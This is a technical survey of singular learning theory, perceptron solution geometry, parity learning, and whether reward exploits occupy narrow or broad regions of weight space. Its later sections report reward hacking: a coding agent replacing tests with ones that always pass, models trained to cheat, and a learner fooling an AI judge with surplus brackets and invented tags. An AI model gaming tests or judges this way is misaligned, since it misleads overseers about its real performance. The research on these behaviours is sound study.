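Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, for which Aoyagi had derived the true values of λ. The estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million weights. When they then trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, larger step sizes, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the estimates of λ and raised test accuracy, even though the training loss fell to zero in most runs. No one knows the true λ of these networks, so only the comparison between them is informative.

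Urdshals, Lau and colleagues extended the estimates to Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025). One estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on a single high-end GPU. As an independent check, they compared λ with how far each model could be compressed. In theory, a network with d weights needs about (λ/d)·log₂(1/ε) bits per weight to keep the rise in loss below ε, because a larger basin tolerates coarser rounding.

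The team rounded the weights to a limited number of evenly spaced values and looked for the smallest number of values that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Over a large part of training, this number rose almost linearly with the estimated λ (R² of at least 0.98), though the fits left out some saved models. The high R² is weaker evidence of a link than it looks, because two quantities that both rise steadily during training will correlate strongly even if neither explains the other. A second method, which removes the less important parts of weight matrices, gave mostly similar results, but for the largest model compressibility stopped changing late in training while λ continued to rise.

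The absolute values of the λ estimates are implausible. Urdshals and colleagues got estimates in the hundreds for models with up to billions of weights. Taken literally, a λ of 500 in a model with 6.9 billion weights would mean that less than a millionth of a bit per weight is enough to halve the error. They list this among several serious problems with the estimator. Sampling was unstable at the theoretically correct β, and the estimates depended on the value they used instead. Proofs that SGLD converges also rely on conditions that don't hold for all neural networks. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) also reports that sampling needed tuning to be numerically stable.

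These problems matter for the takeover formula because it needs actual values of λ. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of 1,000 would shift the predicted takeover by more than a factor of 1,000. Comparisons between saved versions of one model are safer if the error stays about the same throughout training. Urdshals and colleagues assume that it does but haven't shown it.

### Transitions in small models and transformers

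Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested the takeover prediction on a network small enough to know λ exactly. The network has to reproduce six numbers, only one of which is non-zero at a time, after squeezing them through two hidden units. It represents each input as an arrow in a plane, and at the important solutions the tips of the arrows form regular polygons:

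| Solution | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon (one input ignored) | 7 | 0.069 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.048 |

The hexagon fixes three more numbers than the pentagon (two for the sixth arrow's direction and length, and one for a bias), which adds 3/2 to λ. The free energy formula predicted that the hexagon would take over at about 600 examples. When Chen and colleagues sampled from the Bayesian learner's distribution, they saw the change between 600 and 700.

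They also trained the network by SGD on 1,000 examples, enough for the Bayesian learner to favour the hexagon. Runs that started near a four-sided solution stayed at one loss level for a while and then dropped suddenly to the next, and the estimated λ generally rose with each drop. Some runs went from the square to the pentagon, but the team never saw SGD go from the pentagon to the hexagon. They suggest that such a step may be very unlikely if the two regions are far apart or separated by a high barrier.

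Chen and colleagues therefore propose only a one-way link. Their Bayesian antecedent hypothesis holds that when SGD moves between two solutions, a Bayesian learner would make the same move at some sample size. The reverse doesn't follow, because a Bayesian learner can move to a better optimum that SGD, starting from an ordinary solution, never reaches.

According to Carroll, *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024) reports that in transformers, too, the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt emerges in discrete stages. The researchers found these stages by probing the loss around the current weights. Lau and colleagues report that estimates of λ can detect these changes. This shows that λ responds to changes in what a transformer has learned, but it doesn't test whether the free energy formula predicts when the changes happen.

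### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

The hexagon illustrates the general objection that SGD isn't a Bayesian learner. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) treats SGD and Bayesian learning as different methods and calls the Bayesian one the best understood for singular models. The free energy measures how much probability a region holds, but not the slopes and barriers on the way there.

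The one-weight curve shows how large the difference can be. Its pit is a hundred times narrower than its bowl, but the loss in the pit is lower by 1. If this is a loss per example, a Bayesian learner puts more probability in the pit than in the bowl after only five examples. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 steps over the pit however many examples there are.

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse (2023) rejects most of the theory's claims about generalization but doesn't accept this objection, because experiments suggest that gradient descent behaves much like Bayesian sampling. Peleg and Hein's results count against that defence, since SGD did much better than Guess and Check once its starting weights had a suitable scale. Scherlis and Belrose also think that training real networks probably doesn't sample the Bayesian distribution. They note that even SGLD would do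 so only after an unrealistically long time.

### Finite data and nearly degenerate minima

The free energy formula becomes exact as n grows with the number of weights fixed, but large networks have very many weights. In the exchange about basin broadness, the theory's defender wrote that the predicted behaviour already appears at about n = 200. Chen and colleagues' experiment gives some support to predictions at small n, but their network has only 18 weights, and they warn against reading much into the match below n = 400.

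The post *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that large networks could, in the worst case, need a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of weights. It also points out that a small change to the loss can remove exact degeneracy. For example, adding 0.01w² to the loss w⁴ makes the minimum regular and raises λ from 1/4 to 1/2. The added term matters only within about 0.1 of the minimum, where the loss is below 0.0002. A Bayesian learner with far fewer than 5,000 examples can't resolve differences this small, so it behaves as if λ were still close to 1/4. The exact value of 1/2 describes its behavior only when it has many more examples.

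The post gives a more realistic example, in which a network approximates a large weight matrix by a product of two smaller ones. The theory gives a useful answer if the matrix has a few large components and the others are exactly zero. In real networks, the components shrink gradually, without a gap between large and small ones, so the post concludes that setting the small ones to zero gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy.

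However, the post praises the experiments. It interprets the estimated λ as a physical quantity like heat capacity, which describes the loss at the scale of the sampling and remains useful without exact degeneracy. On this view, researchers can still use the estimates to compare networks, but they can't put an estimate into n·L + λ·log n and expect the right answer at other values of n.

### Low λ and simple functions

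Skalse's main objection is that a low λ doesn't guarantee a simple function. Skalse gives the example of a model with 15 weights that computes polynomials up to the fourth degree. The constant term is a single weight, the coefficient of x is a product of two weights, and so on up to the coefficient of x⁴, which is a product of five. Skalse argues that a complicated polynomial can have a lower λ than a simple one in this model, because more of the weights can change without affecting the function.

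A commenter wasn't sure that this holds for the example, and it doesn't. If the loss covers a range of inputs, each of the five coefficients adds 1/2, so λ is 5/2 for every polynomial the model can express. But the general point is correct, as the commenter accepted. For example, a model with one weight w that outputs (1 + (w − 1)³)·x² computes x² at w = 1, where λ is 1/6, and the simpler function 0 at w = 0, where λ is 1/2.

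The commenter replied that λ measures how hard a function is to represent with a particular model's weights, not how simple the function is in any absolute sense. This answers the objection to the mathematics but does not explain why real networks represent useful functions so easily. Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, commented that the theory does not yet cover everything people want it to explain. Skalse thinks the theory may still help with sudden changes during training, such as grokking.

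An exploit could therefore have a lower λ than the intended behaviour if the network's design makes the exploit easy to represent. The exploit would then have lower free energy because it is simpler and scores better, and no amount of data would change that.

### Free energy for rewards

Most of this work concerns prediction, where the loss comes from a probability. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the free energy formula to reinforcement learning by replacing the loss with regret, the difference between the best achievable average reward and a policy's average reward. The paper's idealized learner gives each policy a probability proportional to the policy's prior probability times exp(−n × estimated regret), where n is the number of episodes the learner has seen.

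The takeover condition is the same as before, with the difference in regret in place of ΔL. A policy with a higher reward eventually takes over even if its λ is much higher. The proof requires that no episode can earn more than an optimal policy would earn from the same starting point. This holds, for instance, if the environment has no randomness and the network can represent an optimal policy. In a game of chance, a bad policy could earn more than an optimal one by luck, which would violate this requirement. For local optima, the formula needs a further condition that doesn't always hold.

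The team tested the prediction on a simulated mouse that looks for cheese in a grid of 11 × 11 cells. In some episodes the cheese was always in the top-left corner, and in the others it could be anywhere. A convolutional network trained by a basic policy-gradient method usually went through three policies:

| Policy | Average estimate of λ |
|---|---|
| Move up or left with equal probability | 28 |
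| Head for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| Go straight to the cheese | 329 |

The averages come from 25 runs with the same settings. Regret fell sharply at each change of policy while the estimated λ rose, as the theory predicts. Under some other settings, the network skipped the second policy. Once the mouse went straight to the cheese, the estimated λ gradually fell although the behaviour hardly changed, which suggests that training kept moving towards more degenerate weights that produce the same policy.

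Elliott and colleagues are mainly concerned that a simple policy with a lower reward can persist when training is too short. If training had stopped at the second policy, the mouse would have learned to seek the corner instead of the cheese. But the formula also applies if the intended policy is the simpler one and an exploit has a higher reward. More training would then make the exploit more likely to replace the intended policy.

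The experiment doesn't test that case, because the policy with the highest reward was also the one the designers wanted. It also doesn't show that SGD follows the free energy in general. Elliott and colleagues call the relationship between their idealized learner and SGD an open problem. SGD may fail to reach a high-reward policy that their learner would favour, as it failed to reach the hexagon.

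## Isolated solutions that exist but that algorithms fail to find

SGD never went from the pentagon to the hexagon in Chen and colleagues' runs, but it might have with a longer run or a different starting point. For the binary perceptron, a very simple network, mathematicians have proved that whole classes of algorithms fail to find isolated solutions.

### The binary perceptron

A binary perceptron has n weights, each either 1 or −1, and must satisfy m constraints. Each constraint multiplies the weights by random coefficients and requires the sum of the products to be at least zero. Each constraint represents one training example that the network must classify correctly, so a solution is a setting of the weights with no training errors. The ratio α = m/n is the constraint density.

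For example, a perceptron with three weights might have these two constraints:

3w₁ − 4w₂ + 2w₃ ≥ 0

3w₁ + 2w₂ − 4w₃ ≥ 0

Of the eight possible settings of the three weights, only (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, −1) satisfy both constraints. The distance between two settings is the number of weights in which they differ, which is 2 here. Changing any single weight of either solution breaks a constraint, so both are isolated at distance 1.

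Each random constraint rules out half of all settings, so a perceptron with n binary weights and m constraints has 2^(n−m) solutions on average. In large perceptrons, solutions almost always disappear at a density m/n of about 0.833, below the limit of 1 that this average suggests, because a few unusual sets of constraints with very many solutions raise the average. Krauth and Mézard predicted the 0.833 limit in 1989 with a non-rigorous method from physics, and the last part of the proof came in 2026.

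### Strong freezing

Krauth and Mézard's calculation also suggested that typical solutions lie in very small clusters, far from one another. Huang and Kabashima (2014), in *Origin of the computational hardness for learning with binary synapses*, predicted more specifically that almost every solution is isolated, with the nearest other solution at a distance proportional to n. This property, called strong freezing, should hold at every positive density.

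Mathematicians first proved strong freezing for a symmetric version of the perceptron, in which each total must lie within a band around zero. Gong and Li proved it for the original perceptron and many variants in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* (October 2026).

Strong freezing occurs because every constraint involves every weight. A constraint's total is typically about √n in size, and changing one weight shifts it by about 1. Roughly √n of the constraints have totals close enough to zero for this shift to break them. With 10,000 weights, that is about 100 constraints. If each had an even chance of still holding after the change, all 100 would hold with a probability of about 1 in 10^30, so it is very unlikely that any of the 10,000 possible single-weight changes would give another solution. Changing k weights puts about √(nk) constraints at risk. As k grows, the chance that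 they all still hold falls faster than the number of ways to choose the k weights rises, as long as k is below some small fixed fraction of n.

This calculation is easy to make rigorous for constraints drawn to fit a solution chosen in advance. But such constraints differ detectably from purely random ones, so the result doesn't carry over directly. Gong and Li avoid this problem by making the number of constraints random too, so they don't need to know how much the number of solutions varies.

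### The rare clusters that algorithms find

Huang and Kabashima concluded that the isolation of solutions explains why local search takes exponentially long on large perceptrons. But *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* (Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues, 2015) lists four algorithms that solve perceptrons in time almost proportional to the problem's size, up to a maximum density of between 0.69 and 0.75, depending on the algorithm.

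The team started random walks from the solutions these algorithms found, changing one weight at a time and visiting only other solutions. The walks could still travel a distance proportional to n, so the solutions belonged to large connected clusters. The usual calculations miss these clusters because they average over all solutions, and the clusters contain an exponentially small share of them. The team instead gave more weight to solutions with many neighbours. Their results suggest that nearly every setting at the core of the densest clusters is a solution. They also designed an algorithm to look for dense regions. It worked up to a density of at least 0.65 in almost linear time, while the running time of simulated annealing, a standard random search, grew exponentially.

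These calculations are not rigorous, but in *Binary perceptron*, Abbe, Li and Sly (2021) proved the central claim for low densities. A connected cluster of solutions stretches almost all the way across the space of settings, and an efficient algorithm finds solutions in it.

Proofs that an algorithm works have lagged far behind the experiments. In 1998 Kim and Roche proved that their algorithm succeeds below a density of 0.005, and Li, Schramm and Zhou (2024), in *Discrepancy Algorithms for the Binary Perceptron*, raised the record to 0.1. Jo and Lee (2026), in *The Exact Online Threshold for the Asymmetric Binary Perceptron*, more than tripled it. Their algorithm is online: it receives the coefficients of one weight at a time and must fix that weight before receiving the next. It keeps a running total for each constraint. Each choice can push the totals upwards only slightly, and the density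 the algorithm can reach depends on whether these pushes bring every total above zero by the end.

| Constraint density | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 0.005 | Kim and Roche's algorithm provably succeeds |
| Up to 0.1 | Li, Schramm and Zhou's algorithm provably succeeds |
| Up to 0.327 | Jo and Lee's online algorithm provably succeeds |
| Above 0.367 | No online algorithm can succeed reliably |
| 0.69 to 0.75 | The best heuristic algorithms reach their limits in experiments |
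| About 0.77 | The large connected structure probably breaks up |
| About 0.833 | Solutions stop existing |

In the perceptron, where volume is the number of weight settings, isolated solutions make up almost all of the solution volume. Guess and Check would therefore almost always return an isolated solution, but the efficient algorithms end in clusters that hold a negligible share of the total. This is a counterexample to the idea that learning finds each kind of solution in proportion to its total volume, although these algorithms are not ordinary gradient descent.

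It fits premise 2, the preference for wide regions, much better if width means the size of a single region. Baldassi, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2019), in *Clustering of solutions in the symmetric binary perceptron*, treat isolated solutions as the binary counterpart of the narrowest minima and dense clusters as the counterpart of flat minima. So most solutions in the perceptron are narrow, and wide regions are rare.

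Solutions in dense clusters can also generalize better. When a second perceptron supplies the labels, the solutions that the heuristic algorithms find make fewer errors on new examples than typical solutions do. Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues also trained larger binary networks on MNIST. The networks fit all the training images and misclassified as few as 1.25% of new ones. Their solutions again lay in large connected clusters.

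### Why stable algorithms miss isolated solutions

Even when accessible clusters exist, an algorithm might sometimes find an isolated solution. In *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions*, Gong, Huang, Li and Sellke considered algorithms whose output barely changes when the coefficients change slightly. They proved that in large perceptrons, such an algorithm has a probability of at most about 0.842 of finding a solution that has no other solution within a distance proportional to n.

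The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Run the algorithm, and suppose it finds an isolated solution. Change all the coefficients slightly and run it again. Because the algorithm is stable, the second output is close to the first.
2. If the second run also finds an isolated solution, a small neighbourhood of the first output contains exactly one solution to the changed problem. Let S be the probability of this.
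3. An isolated solution only just satisfies at least one constraint, since changing a single weight is enough to break one. The change in the coefficients therefore breaks it about half the time. The other settings in the neighbourhood violated a constraint to begin with, so each of them also has at most about an even chance of becoming a solution.
4. Since no single setting accounts for most of S, we can split the neighbourhood into two parts that each account for at least a third of it. The product of their chances of containing a solution is then at least (S/3) × (2S/3), or 2S²/9.
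5. Settings in the two parts are very similar, so changes that turn one into a solution tend to help the others too. Both parts therefore contain a solution with a probability of at least 2S²/9.
6. If both parts contain a solution, the neighbourhood has more than one. So 2S²/9 can't exceed 1 − S, which limits S to about 0.842.

This bound would still allow an algorithm to find isolated solutions 80% of the time. A second theorem by the same team shows that if a stable algorithm finds a solution with probability close to 1, the probability that its solution is isolated is close to 0. Otherwise, because neighbouring settings are similar, small changes to the coefficients would too often leave the whole neighbourhood without a solution, and the algorithm would fail more often than assumed. Kim and Roche's algorithm is stable, so the theorem applies to it.

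### Why online algorithms miss them

Nobody has shown that Jo and Lee's algorithm is stable in this sense. Li and Schoenbach closed this gap in *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (November 2026), proving that an online algorithm's probability of returning an isolated solution goes to zero as the perceptron grows. This holds even if the algorithm has unlimited time and memory. The nearest other solution can also be much closer than in the theorem about stable algorithms, since its distance only has to grow faster than (log n)⁴.

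Suppose the algorithm has r weights left to set, and r is smaller than the distance at which solutions count as isolated. Two isolated solutions can't agree on all the weights already set, because they would then be too close together. At most one way of setting the remaining weights leads to an isolated solution, so each of those weights has at most one correct sign.

The coefficients of the remaining weights are all random in the same way, so their order doesn't matter. So an algorithm that often succeeds must usually give a weight the correct sign even if that weight comes next instead of later. Li and Schoenbach show that, for some suitable r, such an algorithm must act as if it applied a single fixed rule to all the remaining weights.

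With a fixed rule, the remaining weights contribute a sum of independent random terms to each total, and such sums are approximately Gaussian. But if only one way of setting the weights works, changing any single weight must break a constraint. At least one total must then be just above its minimum, which confines the totals to a thin layer at the edge of the allowed region. A Gaussian sum rarely falls in such a thin layer.

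Li and Schoenbach think the figure of 0.842 is inherent to the earlier method and that no tuning would reduce it to zero. Running a stable algorithm many times wouldn't obviously help it find isolated solutions reliably either, because recognizing a success would require ruling out every other solution within a large distance, and there is no obvious efficient way to do that.

### How far the theorems apply to extreme optima

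These theorems are the clearest support for step 3 of the four-step argument, that training doesn't find extreme solutions however well they score. But all solutions to a perceptron score the same, so an algorithm that misses the isolated ones gets the same score if it can find others.

The densities between 0.75 and 0.833 are a closer comparison, because perfect solutions exist there but nobody knows an efficient way to find them. Even so, these solutions aren't much better than what algorithms can reach. At a density of 0.83, an algorithm that works up to 0.75 could satisfy 0.75n constraints and ignore the other 0.08n. It would satisfy about half of the ignored ones by chance, so it would violate only about 5% of all constraints. An extreme optimum, by contrast, would score far above anything nearby. Li, Schramm and Zhou also caution that better algorithms might close the gap between 0.75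 and 0.833.

The constraints are also random, so they contain no information about any particular isolated solution. This changes when a second perceptron, the teacher, supplies the labels. Above a density of about 1.245, the teacher's weights are the only solution. The four heuristic algorithms have trouble at densities between about 1 and 1.5, but they work well at higher densities. Each extra example gives more information about the teacher's weights. An isolated solution can therefore be easy to find if the data provide enough information about it.

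*Learning may need only a few bits of synaptic precision* (2016) reports the same mix of isolated solutions and accessible dense regions for weights with several discrete levels as for binary weights. Networks with continuous weights and many more weights than constraints usually have connected solutions instead, so this form of strong freezing doesn't occur.

Finally, the theorems cover only some algorithms. Gradient descent isn't online in Li and Schoenbach's sense, because it revises every weight at every step. To apply the theorem about stable algorithms to a training method, someone would have to show that small changes in the data barely change the final weights.

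### Parities and the missing slope

Training networks with continuous weights can also fail for a reason unrelated to isolation. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained networks on parities, where the label depends on whether a hidden subset of the d input bits contains an odd or even number of ones. A network with one hidden layer of 10d units can represent every such function, but with about 30 bits, training never got beyond chance in a reasonable time.

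There are 2^d possible subsets, and the gradient contains almost no information about which one is correct. The team proved that the variance of the gradient across the possible targets is at most

G² / 2^d

where G limits how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. The typical difference is the square root of this, so with 30 bits it is at most G/32,768.

Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. For each weight, the gradient depends on the target only through the correlation between the labels and a fixed function of the inputs, the derivative of the output with respect to that weight. A fixed function can't correlate strongly with many uncorrelated functions. Its squared correlations with all 2^d parities add up to at most G², so their average is at most G²/2^d.

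The one-weight curve with a pit had the same problem, since the slope outside the pit carried no information about it. The bound on the gradient holds for any architecture, even when the solution is neither sharp nor isolated. Here, the lack of a slope toward the solution is enough by itself to keep training from finding it.

If only a few bits matter, training can succeed. With 30 bits and a subset of three, there are only 4,060 possible targets, and the same bound allows a typical difference of about G/64. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak et al., 2022) found that various networks learn such sparse parities in a number of steps that grows roughly as a power of the number of bits, with an exponent that depends on the size of the subset. Accuracy stays near chance for a long time and then jumps. The paper showed that SGD steadily strengthens the correct solution long before the loss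 visibly falls, rather than finding it by blind search. A flat loss curve is therefore weak evidence that training can't reach a solution.

According to *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020), SGD can also learn full parities in polynomial time if the batches are small enough and the starting weights are carefully constructed. These weights don't depend on which parity is to be learned. Averaging the gradient over all inputs hides the parity. Gradients from individual examples contain enough information to reconstruct it, but training from ordinary starting weights doesn't use that information.

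### The XORSAT exception

Gaussian elimination, a simple method that uses the structure of the problem, learns parities easily. Let xᵢ be 1 if position i belongs to the hidden subset and 0 if not. If an input has ones in positions 1, 2 and 5 and its label is "odd", then x₁ + x₂ + x₅ is odd. If another example shows that x₁ + x₂ + x₄ is even, adding the two equations cancels x₁ and x₂ and leaves x₄ + x₅ odd. The method repeats this step until it has solved for every variable, and the work grows only as a power of the number of variables.

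Random XORSAT problems consist of many parity equations, each with k randomly chosen variables. Above a certain density of equations, the solutions split into exponentially many well-separated clusters. Yung (2024), in *Limits of Sequential Local Algorithms on the Random k-XORSAT Problem*, proves that several algorithms that set one variable at a time, looking only at nearby equations, fail above that density. The proofs require k to be at least 9 or 13, depending on the algorithm. Gaussian elimination finds a solution at every density where solutions exist.

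It can also return solutions that are isolated in the same sense as in the perceptron. Gong and Li note that in a regular version, where every variable appears in at least three equations, the distance between any two solutions is proportional to the number of variables. *3-Regular 3-XORSAT Planted Solutions Benchmark of Classical and Quantum Heuristic Optimizers* (2021) tested general-purpose solvers, including a quantum device, on problems of this kind with a single solution. Every solver's running time grew exponentially.

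According to *How we are leading a 3-XORSAT challenge* (2021), the main difficulty in a 3-XORSAT problem is finding the solution while moving around a flat landscape, rather than getting over barriers. The contest the paper describes banned Gaussian elimination, which would have made the problem easy.

Isolated solutions are therefore not hard for every method to find. A trained network that searches for plans could use a method suited to the problem, even if gradient descent on the network's own weights couldn't find isolated solutions.

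However, *Spectral Planting and the Hardness of Refuting Cuts, Colorability, and Communities* (2020) points out that Gaussian elimination fails if even the best assignment violates a small fraction of the equations. In that case, for equations with three variables each, the best known methods for detecting such an assignment need on the order of n^(3/2) equations, where n is the total number of variables.

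## Whether high-reward exploits occupy narrow or broad regions of parameter space

The perceptron and parity results concern solutions that training data provide little or no guidance toward. Many reward exploits could be far easier to find because they need only abilities that a network already has. Premise 1 of the four-step argument is that extreme solutions are rare and narrow. Whether this holds in weight space depends on what the exploit requires.

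### General dispositions and exact keys

Suppose a coding agent earns a reward when its program passes a set of tests, and it can edit the test file. It can earn the full reward on every task, including impossible ones, by replacing the tests with ones that always pass. A language model that can already edit files needs only a stronger tendency to pass the tests by any means to do this. No honest programmer could match its score, but the score is that extreme because the environment lets the agent change the tests. In other environments, the same tendency would produce other exploits, such as copying an answer that someone left in a folder.

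A second reward might require the agent to type one particular 20-digit code that appears nowhere in its training data or surroundings. No general tendency helps, because the weights have to contain the code itself.

A simple model illustrates how much narrow and broad regions can differ in volume. Suppose the tendency to cheat switches on when the weights move at least 2σ along one direction, and we add random noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. The noise along any single direction also has standard deviation σ, so it switches the tendency on in about 2.3% of draws, however many weights the network has. If a behaviour instead needs the weights to move to the correct side in each of 100 independent directions, half of all draws meet any one condition, but only (½)^100 of them, or about 1 in 10^30, meet all 100.

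The same argument applies to the code. On a given prompt, a network that always picks its most likely next token outputs at most one code. The shares of parameter space that produce each of the 10^20 possible codes therefore add up to at most 1, so the average share is at most 1 in 10^20. A few codes, such as twenty zeros, probably have much larger shares than an arbitrary code.

Blind guessing would practically never find such a code. Yet 1 in 10^20 is vastly larger than the share that Scherlis and Belrose estimated for Pythia 31M, which training did find. Training can't reach the code mainly because a reward for only the complete code provides no gradient towards it. If the reward increased with each correct digit, training could find the digits one at a time, even though the final target would be just as small.

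Some evidence suggests that language models already represent the general tendency to take shortcuts before reward training. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a model trained on programming problems, once with write access that allowed it to cheat and once without. The researchers extracted directions in the model's internal activations that correspond to three concepts, one of which was taking shortcuts. After either kind of training, these directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with those in the original model, where 1 means identical. So learning to cheat did not require a new representation of shortcuts. The similarity doesn't measure how far the weights had to move before the model acted on that representation, or how wide the region of cheating models is.

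### Useful behaviours near pretrained weights

Reinforcement learning on language models starts from pretrained weights, so the volume that matters most is the volume nearby. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measured how often random noise improves a pretrained model. They define the solution density as

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

where θ stands for the pretrained weights, s is the score on a task, m is the required improvement and ε is Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.005 for each weight. If 30 of 1,000 noisy copies score at least five points higher than the original, δ(5 points) is about 3%.

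For Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, the density of improved copies rose steadily with size. The small models were near local peaks of accuracy, while the large ones had many higher points around them. Most of the improved copies were specialists that gained on some tasks and lost on others. Gan and Isola note that this is compatible with a flat minimum of the pretraining loss, because that loss averages over many tasks. A wide basin of the pretraining loss can therefore contain steep rises in a particular reward.

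They turned the finding into a training method called RandOpt, which makes up to 5,000 noisy copies of a model, keeps the 50 that score best on a small set of examples, and combines their answers to each new question by vote. On models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, it mostly matched or beat PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods, for the same amount of training computation. But the models trained with PPO and GRPO gave only one answer per question. They improved when a vote over 50 answers was used for them too, and a single RandOpt copy did much worse than the group of 50. Part of RandOpt's gain was also superficial. On a set of school mathematics problems, correcting the format of answers added 19.0 percentage points to a 3-billion-weight model's accuracy, and solving problems it had previously got wrong added 12.3.

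Pretraining was essential, since adding noise to untrained models achieved almost nothing. A small experiment by Gan and Isola suggests why. They trained simple networks to continue curves, then tested noisy copies of them on a straight line. When the networks had been trained on several kinds of curve, their noisy copies continued the line in many different ways, some of them correct. None of the noisy copies of untrained networks was useful. If this carries over to exploits, the ones closest to a language model's weights should resemble behaviour that was common in its training text, such as cheating on tests, rather than behaviour that was rare there, such as producing a particular 20-digit code.

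Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains but dispute the explanation. They left the weights alone and gave each copy a random, permanent preference for some tokens over others, by adding a fixed bias to the scores from which the model picks its next token. They then selected the best copies and let them vote, as before. They also tried voting over ordinary random samples from the original model, with no selection. The table shows percentage accuracy for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, with 5,000 copies for noise in the weights and 1,000 for the token biases:

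| Task | Original model | Noise in all weights | Random token biases | Voting only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (reaching a target number by arithmetic) | 66.6 | 91.7 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.5 | 89.8 | 91.9 | 89.4 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 63.3 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 77.7 |
| USPTO (classifying chemical reactions) | 28.6 | 42.6 | 42.7 | 36.3 |

With equal numbers of copies, weight noise and token biases were statistically indistinguishable for 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Dufour and colleagues also found that small changes to the weights act largely through shifts in token preferences. A linear approximation of those shifts reproduced about 90% of the changes in the model's first-choice token.

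The rebuttal changes what the solution density is evidence for, but the density itself is real, since noisy copies do score higher. An exploit that needs only a shift in token preferences, such as a habit of very short answers, could well occupy a broad region. The experiments give much less reason to expect a broad region for an exploit that needs new computation. Dufour and colleagues tested language models only up to 7 billion weights, and they don't rule out useful structure in weight space.

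Neither team set out to measure exploits, but one result comes close to doing so. On the chemistry task, adding random noise to a 1.5-billion-weight model, selecting the best-scoring copies and having them vote raised its score to 24.9%, while voting alone never scored above 6.9%. The selected copies mostly favoured the most common type of reaction, which they predicted for 76% of the examples. Always choosing that type would have scored 31.9%. Selection by score therefore found a crude shortcut that involves little or no chemistry, and it needed only a limited number of random draws.

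### Constant shifts and arbitrary rules

If a general tendency is easier to switch on than an arbitrary rule is to store, fine-tuning should change a model more simply in the first case. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, looked at what fine-tuning adds to a model's activations. They split the change into a part that is the same for every input and a part that varies with the input. They then kept only the constant part and measured how much of the improvement from LoRA fine-tuning remained, averaged over 18 language models:

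| What the model learned | Share of the gain that remained |
|---|---|
| 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks | 85% |
| Traits, such as a persona or an answer format | 88% |
| Transformations, such as repeating the last word | 92% |
| Arbitrary maps (a letter cipher and a lookup table) | 74% |

They also trained constant shifts directly, one vector per layer. On the 17 tasks, these shifts averaged 74.6% accuracy, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% for the original models. For one model with 1.5 billion weights, the shift had about 40,000 numbers and the LoRA update had 9.2 million.

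A tendency to pass tests by any means is more like a trait and a secret code is more like a map, so the results fit the idea that general exploits are easier to switch on. The contrast is weaker than it appears in the table, though. A constant shift trained directly on one of the maps did as well as LoRA, so even an arbitrary map doesn't need a change that varies with the input. None of the traits involved cheating. A behaviour that takes few numbers to specify could still occupy little volume, because those numbers have to be close to particular values. The trained shifts pointed in roughly the same direction as the constant part of LoRA's change, with an average cosine similarity of 0.64 on the tasks, compared with 0.06 for LoRA updates with random weights.

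### Reward surfaces and the surroundings of exploits

Plots of the reward around trained policies show its peaks more directly. Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022), in *Cliff Diving*, made such plots for 27 widely used games and simulated control tasks. They took the best policy that PPO found for each, moved its weights along two random directions and recorded the average score. Easy tasks had broad peaks, some filling the whole plot. Tasks with rare rewards often had surfaces that were flat or covered in spikes.

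The plots for three games with rare rewards, *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Solaris* and *Venture*, showed that training had missed higher peaks close to the policy. For *Private Eye*, a much higher peak lay farther away, beyond a large region where the score was zero. A random plane through a high-dimensional space is very unlikely to cross a region that is tiny in most directions, so the missed peaks were probably fairly broad. Training more likely missed them because no slope led to them than because they were narrow. However, they were peaks in the ordinary game score, and the policies there were still weak, so they provide little evidence about exploits.

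Sullivan and colleagues also plotted the reward along its gradient, where it often changed much faster than in random directions. In many environments the reward held steady or rose for a short distance and then dropped sharply. A2C, an older method, often went over these cliffs, while PPO, which limits how much each update can change the policy, tended to avoid them. A peak that looks broad when plotted along random directions can therefore end abruptly in the direction that training takes.

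The best evidence that exploits are sharp comes from Ackermann and colleagues' work on language models. In one experiment, a small language model learned to answer school mathematics problems, and a second model judged the answers. Without any safeguard, the learner began adding surplus brackets and invented tags that fooled the judge. A larger learner, with 1.5 billion weights, went from 37.5% of answers actually correct to 1.9%. Ackermann and colleagues then trained on

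reward − γ · (length of the gradient)²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. This steers training away from places where the reward changes steeply with the weights. The larger learner now reached 67.8%, compared with 55.5% when they used the standard penalty for departing from the original model.

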